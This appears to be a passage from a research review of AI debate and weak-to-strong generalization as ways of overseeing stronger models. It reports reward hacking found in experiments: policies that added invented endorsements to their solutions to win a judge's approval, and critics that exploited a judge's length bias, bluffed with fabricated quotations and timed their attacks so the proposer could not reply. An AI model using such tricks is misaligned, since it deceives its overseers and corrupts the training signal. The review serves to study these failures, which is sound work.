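TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way, but counts rejected wrong answers as successes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60% of answers are correct and the judge accepts every answer, its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. The figures below give macro-F1 multiplied by 100, in points.

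| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
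| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. With debate, they accepted a share of wrong solutions that was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and they rejected about the same share of correct ones. This would be valuable in training, where accepting a flawed solution rewards the model for it. For the other two judges, the experiments were large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points.

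One of debate's gains, 14.0 points with the Qwen3.5-35B judge, is probably too high. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. These instructions led it to reject too many correct solutions in consultancy, where it had no critic to help it. With simpler instructions, its consultancy score rose and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points, which the team treats as the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat this test on the puzzles.

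Further argument after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A second consultant was also not an effective substitute for the critic. On code, judges who read two consultants, each defending its own solution, did not improve significantly in the larger Qwen pairing and got worse in the smaller one.

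### The gap between critic and judge

Debate helped in some pairings and had no effect in others. Elasky and colleagues proposed that it helps only if the critic is better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The first condition concerns how well the critic judges solutions compared with the judge, rather than how well it solves problems. Every critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference could not explain which pairings succeeded. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge at classifying solutions, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge, and judges that saw the critic's assessment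 scored within three points of the critic.

To test the second condition, the team reviewed samples of the judges' written verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited had done so 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate was 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it was 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. Adding a critic apparently led these two judges to do less work of their own.

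Checking doesn't always help. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or lowered their accuracy. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' good reasoning with worse reasoning of their own. A judge may therefore need to be fairly capable before its checking helps.

Five pairings are too few to test this explanation properly. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, and two of them worked on much harder problems. The critic's lead over the judge may therefore be a proxy for general capability, as the team acknowledges. Measuring that lead also requires known answers, so it would be difficult to use as a test before deploying debate on problems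 whose answers nobody can check.

### A capability threshold for the judge?

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three sets of mathematics problems and put more emphasis on the judge's ability. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task, which the post attributed to the judge being above a capability threshold that varies by subject. The gpt-oss pairing, which had failed on code, counted as a success in mathematics. This result is consistent with a separate threshold for each subject, but separate thresholds predict less than a single threshold would.

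The mathematics results look different when the comparison is with a judge who sees only the solution.

| Macro-F1 × 100, mathematics | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

All three judges did worse after reading a consultant's defence of the solution than without it. The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that the defence persuaded judges to agree. For gpt-oss, debate avoided this harm but didn't improve on the judge's own assessment, and for Qwen3-4B it left the judge worse off. Only the strongest pairing gained by the stricter standard. On code and puzzles, however, the three gains were still 15 to 19 points by that standard. With debate, the Gemini 3 Flash judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.906 on the puzzles,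 though it could solve only an eighth of them itself. This is the best evidence so far that a less able judge with full access can benefit from debate.

The post also reported a finding that undermines the second condition. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it recognised correctly, was 0.875 on problems where the Qwen3.5-122B critic was right and 0.466 where the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of debate's current success probably comes from the critic's superior judgement, with the judge largely deferring to it despite instructions to check both sides. The judge may write out a calculation and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

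If so, the result depends heavily on the critic being honest. The critics in these experiments could agree with the proposer and had no incentive to mislead the judge. A commenter objected that this was closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format isn't adversarial, and they plan to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial formats.

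The same commenter argued that macro-F1 could favour debate because it rewards judges whose verdicts are evenly split between accepting and rejecting. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures. On puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 10.8 points for the Gemini pairing and 10.9 for the Claude pairing, and on code it did so by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing. These gains are smaller than those on macro-F1, but all three are statistically significant.

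### People as judges of unfamiliar claims

Human judges with full access are harder to study, partly because experimenters need models that argue well for wrong answers. Researchers at New York University ran two pilots in which people with no programming experience decided which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they dropped the project in that form mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

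Carro and colleagues used factual claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, and the judge could see all the text. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

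When individuals read a debate and decided alone, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The contrast is less decisive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Guessing again would have improved that group's accuracy on average, and 57.6% is not far above 50%.

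Combining several people's verdicts gave better results. In a confidence-weighted vote among people who had read the same debate, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. More confident readers were also right more often, with 74.0% of those at least 75% confident judging correctly, compared with 61.3% of all readers. Confidence isn't always such a good guide, since Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias* that people checking AI answers became more confident even when the answers were wrong.

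Model judges read the same debates, and their results varied widely.

| Accuracy (%), no beliefs assigned | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, which ended up close to guessing, are statistically significant. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with nearly the same accuracy but moved in opposite directions, so knowledge of the subject does not predict which models benefit.

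To make the models more like the human participants, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. After reading a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away from false beliefs, and its accuracy in those cases rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It's unclear how much this reveals about prejudice in model judges, since a model that sticks to an assigned belief may just be following its instructions.

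### Upgrading the judge, the debaters or both

Elasky's team ran the cleanest test of a stronger judge. They kept the solutions and arguments from the larger Qwen pairing on code and changed only the judge, from Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic.

| Macro-F1 × 100, code | Qwen3.5-35B judge | Qwen3.5-122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 80.5 |
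| Debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

Upgrading the judge raised its score by 14 points when it worked alone and by almost nothing when it had a critic. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the consultancy score rose closer to the debate score. This is what the critic–judge gap predicts, since the smaller judge already matched the critic's assessments and a better judge had little to gain from the same critic. The smaller judge with a good critic scored slightly higher than the larger judge alone.

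Judges can also be too weak to benefit from debate. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone in the 2024 tests without a hidden text, Qwen3-4B did no better on code and worse in mathematics, and Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points on Carro and colleagues' claims. The tasks and debate formats differed, but each judge was the smallest or joint smallest model in its experiment. A moderate upgrade might therefore make debate useful to such a judge, while a larger one could make the debaters unnecessary. Engels and colleagues found that a judge's score in debates rises with its general ability, but this doesn't show that debate helps stronger judges more.

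There is much less evidence about upgrading only the debaters. Carro and colleagues used the same debater throughout, and in Elasky's pairings the critic, the proposer and the judge all changed together. That leaves the 2024 Elo experiment, which found a slight upward trend but used models that are now very old. The critic–judge gap suggests that a better critic should help as long as the judge can use its objections. In the logic puzzles, the judge couldn't use them and got the answer wrong even though the honest debater had found the flaw.

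A stronger debater could also make arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. Michael and colleagues raised the possibility of a stalemate in which this is the best strategy for both sides. Free-form debate doesn't prevent this, because the models can argue however they like. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the weaknesses of this format. Theorists have proposed more structured versions that would limit what a dishonest debater can gain from complexity.

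The two Qwen pairings on code come closest to showing what happens when all the models improve together. The larger pairing upgraded the proposer and critic from Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.5-122B and the judge from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-35B. The judge's score with debate rose from 73.9 to 83.3, even though the model it was overseeing had also improved. Debate had no advantage over consultancy in the smaller pairing, but in the larger one it led by 14.0 points, or 7.3 with the simpler instructions. The solutions being judged also changed, so some of the difference may be because they were easier or harder to assess.

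## Debate used as a training signal: whether the judge holds up as the policy improves

In most experiments so far, models argued, a judge decided, and nobody changed the models afterwards. The original 2018 proposal was more demanding, since it used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. Training may make the debating model, called the policy, much stronger while the judge stays the same. The policy may also learn to make more of the errors that the judge lets through.

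Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far this can go without an opponent. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems, and the same model judged the answers without seeing the solutions. Training towards accepted answers raised the acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was that low because Zhou stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, in order to leave room for errors. If a is the share of answers that are correct, c the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

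acceptance rate − a = (1 − a)w − a(1 − c)

The judge can overstate the policy's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason in writing and started at 84% accuracy, the gap between its judged and actual accuracy after training was only about 9 percentage points.

### Self-play on hidden texts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first paper to show a clear gain from training debaters. An earlier attempt had found no significant improvement. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, arguing for assigned answers to questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the researchers sampled two versions of a speech, played both debates to the end, and used the judge's final confidence to estimate which version was better. They then trained the model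 to prefer that version. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a consultant in the same way also made it more convincing, raising its win rate from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

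The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters' win rates correlated closely with those from the original judge (0.98), but the consultants' correlated much less (0.51), so the consultant seems to have learned what worked on one particular judge.

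This was a fairly easy test for the judge, which was a far more capable model than the debaters and whose only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the text. Training was also limited to two rounds on a few thousand pairs of speeches. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

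Kenton and colleagues' August 2026 experiment mainly asked whether the judge holds up as the policy improves. They see debate as a training aid, and at deployment they would keep only the model's first answer and discard the critic and any later turns. The experiment used competition-style mathematics problems, half for training and half for validation. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that.

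A round of training with debate worked as follows:

1. The policy, acting as generator, reasoned privately and then wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acted as critic. It read the solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
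4. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. The policy learned from both roles.

The baseline had no critic, and the judge voted on the solution alone. A third version replaced the judge with an automatic check against the correct answer, which gives an approximate upper limit. The other two versions used the correct answers only for measurement.

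The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts agree with the truth on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. With TP, FP and FN defined as for F1, and TN for the number of wrong answers the judge rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Like macro-F1, the MCC prevents a judge from doing well by accepting everything.

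| Source of reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate raised the peak by 2.11 points before rounding and the automatic check raised it by 4.67, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. That fraction is uncertain because the upper limit, the automatic check's peak, comes from a single training run. The lower end of its 95% interval is 75.9%, which would put the share recovered at about two thirds. The baseline figure pools three runs and the debate figure pools four. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

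The results after the peak matter more in practice. In the baseline, accuracy peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With debate, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run and would probably train well past its best point.

The baseline policy used obvious tricks. It began adding approving remarks to its solutions, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

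In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 has already been typed. The policy answered 2⁷ = 128, reasoning that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, but it assumed that letter 9 comes next. Letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so if k earlier letters remain there are k + 2 possibilities, and the correct total is 704. The policy then added a long series of invented endorsements, and the judge accepted its answer.

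Debate training used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A policy that changes more slowly should take longer to learn to fool the judge, so slower training may partly explain why the judge held up under debate. Later versions of the generator and critic stopped clearly beating earlier ones after about 40% of the run, which suggests that training had settled rather than merely lagged behind. A baseline trained at the lower rate for longer would have been a better check.

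### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

The same team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline policy learned to exploit this weaker judge even faster. Adding a critic slowed the judge's decline, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. Validation accuracy was lowest for the baseline, higher with a critique, and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. That last policy was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone.

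In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference because one critique was already enough to keep the judge's performance steady. Elasky and colleagues had also found no benefit from rebuttals when judging debates without training, but they did not assume this would hold during training.

The arguments were often bad. The critic facing the weakened judge relied on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the generator used bold text, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal than when it saw only the critique.

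The team also tried starting training with players instructed to mislead. A generator told to give convincing wrong answers soon stopped doing so, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as an ordinary generator. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept fabricating errors throughout training, which made the judge's verdicts worse, but the generator still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Training easily overrides instructions, so these results are only mild evidence about a model with dishonest habits of its own.

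### Critics that exploit the judge

All of these results depend on the limit on the critic's length. Kenton and colleagues describe preliminary runs without a limit, in which the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long arguments, and the critic had learned to exploit this. The researchers now expect a debater to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. Adding a critic protects the judge from the generator, but the critic can also win by exploiting the judge.

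The 150-word limit is a drawback because some errors take longer to explain. Two further tests suggest that conveying the truth to the judge is a bottleneck. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

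In another set of training runs from 2026, the generator kept improving even though the critic was exploitative. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, working on the harder problems in the standard MATH collection. One judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the other was the same Qwen model as the debaters. With the Llama judge, training with debate made proposals more accurate than training on the judge's verdict alone, but less accurate than training on correct answers.

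But after about 50 training steps with the longer debate format, the Llama judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to say in its first critique that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

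A policy can improve while its judge gets worse because training depends on differences in reward. These runs compared each proposal's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic later cuts these rates to 40% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive a higher reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favors them. The gap has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 35, however, and if it disappeared, the policy would have nothing useful to learn from.

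Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results partly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, and they suspect that this is why the other team capped its responses at 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore reflect learning to work within the cap. In the Gemini experiment, the policy still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions, and the critic's word limit was much tighter. The ranking of the methods in the Qwen experiment is tentative, because the team used a single random seed and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline's.

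### Does the critic need to be trained?

Debate could help only because the judge reads a criticism, in which case an untrained critic would be enough. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026, using best-of-N sampling as a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, this came to more than 50,000 texts and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

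The researchers could then adjust the pressure on each player separately. More pressure on the critic meant choosing critiques that lowered the judge's estimate the most, and more pressure on the proposer meant choosing solutions that did best against those critiques. The 28 questions were a mix of programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean.

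Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the programming solutions less accurate but improved accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the loss of accuracy on programming and the proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. As with the critiques, selecting for the best rebuttals added little.

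The averages concealed some variation between programming problems. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten, because they were more likely to contain an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting for them made results worse. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly when the researchers averaged the judge's estimates over many of them. Looking for the single most damaging critique added little, except on programming with rebuttals.

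These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a generator trained with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. One likely reason is that best-of-N only chooses among answers the model would already have written, whereas training can teach the model a trick that works on every question, such as the fake endorsements. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, policies trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of their reward on new problems than policies trained on correct answers did. This suggests that ways of persuading a judge carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A fixed critic may cope with the best of 20 ordinary solutions but not with a policy that has adapted to it throughout training.

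The best-of-N experiment is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic. Arcadia Alignment calls its evidence on this inconclusive because the estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger. The debaters could not reason privately, so critics often made several false accusations before finding a real flaw, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

### Prover–estimator debate

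Changing the rules of debate might restrain dishonest debaters better than a word limit does. In prover–estimator debate, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator states how probable each one is. The prover then picks the smaller claim it thinks the estimator has misjudged most, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check directly. This is meant to stop a dishonest prover from hiding a flaw in a part of the argument that is too hard to examine. The theory shows that honest play is rewarded under certain assumptions, but it doesn't show that models will learn to play honestly.

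*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained two players, a prover and an estimator, on questions about QuALITY stories, with larger models checking the final claims. The experiments began with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and also tried 3-billion and 8-billion versions. Neither player learned reliably at any size. The estimator's error fluctuated without a clear downward trend, even though its training used the checkers' verdicts. The 1-billion-parameter prover barely changed during training, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

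Guan and Hou argue that the problem comes from a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. Their experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the models were too small to break down an argument about a long story. They list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. Because the prover never became good at the game, the runs also provide little evidence about whether the estimator would hold up against a strong prover.

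### Longer training or stronger models?

Most of this evidence comes from making one policy better through training or selection. Fewer experiments changed which models took part.

| Experiment | Training or selection | Model strength |
|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Up to two rounds of training | Same debater and training judge throughout |
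| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Full training runs | Same models, but with a restricted judge in some runs |
| Qwen debaters on MATH | About 100 training steps | Two judges of different strength |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-N, no training | Three debaters and three judges, as checks on the main result |
| Guan and Hou | 100 or more rounds of training | Three sizes, with both players changed together |

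None of these experiments trained successively larger policies by debate against the same judge. That comparison would show whether debate keeps working as the capability gap between policy and judge widens. A longer training run is only a partial substitute, because it also gives the policy more practice at exploiting the judge.

There is a little more evidence about stronger judges. In the Qwen runs, the critic also exploited the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely. Zhou gave the wrong answers from the school mathematics experiment to larger judges that had not been used in training.

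| Wrong answers accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| 8-billion-parameter judge | 59% | 83% |
| 14-billion-parameter judge | 57% | 77% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but training against the small one made the errors more convincing to all three judges. A panel of three judges, each from a different model family, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers when a unanimous vote was required.

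The judge's procedure mattered more than its size. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was marking. This fix depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. If it commits independently and accepts only matching answers, the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The 4-billion-parameter judge could solve about 93% of them. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two thirds of its problems, so with the same procedure it could accept up to a third of the wrong answers, or more if the policy's remaining mistakes were on the hardest problems.

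## Training strong models on weak labels: gains across model sizes

Debate and critique are meant to make an overseer's verdicts more accurate. Another approach trains a model on the verdicts as they are and relies on it becoming more accurate than those labels. A capable model may already know how to do the task from pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. The labels would then only need to indicate which of its abilities to use, and a fair number of wrong labels might do little harm. But the model could just as easily learn to reproduce the overseer's mistakes, since training rewards it for matching the labels, including the wrong ones.

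In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained large models on labels from a small model, which stood in for the human overseer. The large models nearly always became more accurate than the small one, an effect the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization.

### The procedure and the performance gap recovered

The experiment needs a task with known answers, and runs as follows:

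1. The researchers finetune a small pretrained model on correct answers, where finetuning means further training on a particular task. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels examples that it hasn't seen before, and gets some of them wrong.
3. The researchers finetune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone.
4. They finetune another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision.

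The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak)/(ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling model despite the wrong labels in its training data. Kenton and colleagues' debate training recovered about 45% of a similar gap, measured from a different baseline.

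PGR says how much of the available improvement the student achieved, and it can rise while the student makes more errors.

| Invented figures | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 75% | 80% | 0.75 | 25% |
| Larger student | 60% | 84% | 90% | 0.80 | 16% |
| Harder questions | 40% | 64% | 70% | 0.80 | 36% |

The larger student makes fewer errors than the original one, but it falls 6 points short of its ceiling instead of 5. On the harder questions, PGR is just as high, but the student is wrong more than a third of the time. People tend to give better models harder work, so a rising PGR would not guarantee fewer mistakes. PGR is also noisy when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. A two-point change in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.1 if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, but by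 0.5 if the gap is only 4 points.

### Results by task in 2023

Burns and colleagues used a series of models built the same way, the largest of which was GPT-4. It used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The models are now old, so the trends across model sizes matter more than the absolute levels of performance.

The researchers used three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they converted 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into choices between two answers. In the chess puzzles, the model had to produce the best next move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several chatbot responses people had preferred, using the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

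| Task | PGR with ordinary finetuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

A better supervisor also raised PGR on the language tasks and the chess puzzles. But if people are the supervisors, their ability will stay roughly constant while models improve, so the trend with student size matters more. That trend was encouraging on language tasks, but on chess puzzles with a fixed supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of a growing gap, and their accuracy levelled off or possibly declined.

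Reward modelling is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people, unless researchers improve it.

They tried three improvements, each of which helped mainly on one kind of task.

The most successful method was the confidence loss, which adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It was slightly worse than ordinary finetuning for small students, and it also made results worse on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even with correct labels.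 This makes sense because the method can only help if the student's confident answers are usually right.

In bootstrapping, the supervisor does not label data for the largest model directly. It labels data for a slightly larger model than itself, which then labels data for a still larger one. On chess puzzles, accuracy had levelled off as students got larger, but with two intermediate models it kept rising. Preliminary tests showed only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Bootstrapping would be expected to help most on chess, where a wide gap between supervisor and student reduced performance the most.

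For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without telling it which responses people preferred. This generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model given the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the point where accuracy on the correct answers peaked, PGR reached 30% to 40%, but a developer without those answers couldn't do this. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the extra text may have given the student information that a real weak supervisor could not provide.

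### Why larger students copied fewer errors

On a task with two possible answers, the student's accuracy depends on how often it accepts the supervisor's correct labels and how often it copies the wrong ones. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, p the share of its correct labels that the student agrees with, and q the share of its wrong labels that the student agrees with. Then

student's accuracy = ap + (1 − a)(1 − q)

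Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student agrees with 95% of its correct labels and 55% of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy is then 57% + 18% = 75%. If a larger student agreed with the same share of correct labels but only 45% of the wrong ones, its accuracy would be 79%.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to memorise those errors and their training rewarded them for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when they see limited data. The confidence loss further reduced the copying of errors.

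Students of all sizes still copied some errors. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, but the actual students often agreed considerably more often than that. When the capability gap was wide, a student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. On language tasks with a wide gap, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with stopping when the student best fitted the weak labels. With the confidence loss, the difference was only about 5 points.

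Two other experiments support the idea that weak labels draw out existing knowledge. In the first, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks when shown just five correctly labelled examples as they did after finetuning, so finetuning added little. In the second, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on correct answers was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate on the model finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct answers. Finetuning on weak labels had apparently made the correct answers easier for a probe to read, although the model's own outputs were less accurate than the probe's.

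### Open models reproduce the effect

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with openly available models, following the setup of an earlier reproduction by Scherlis and colleagues (2024). They trained every pairing of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) and three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence loss.

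| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

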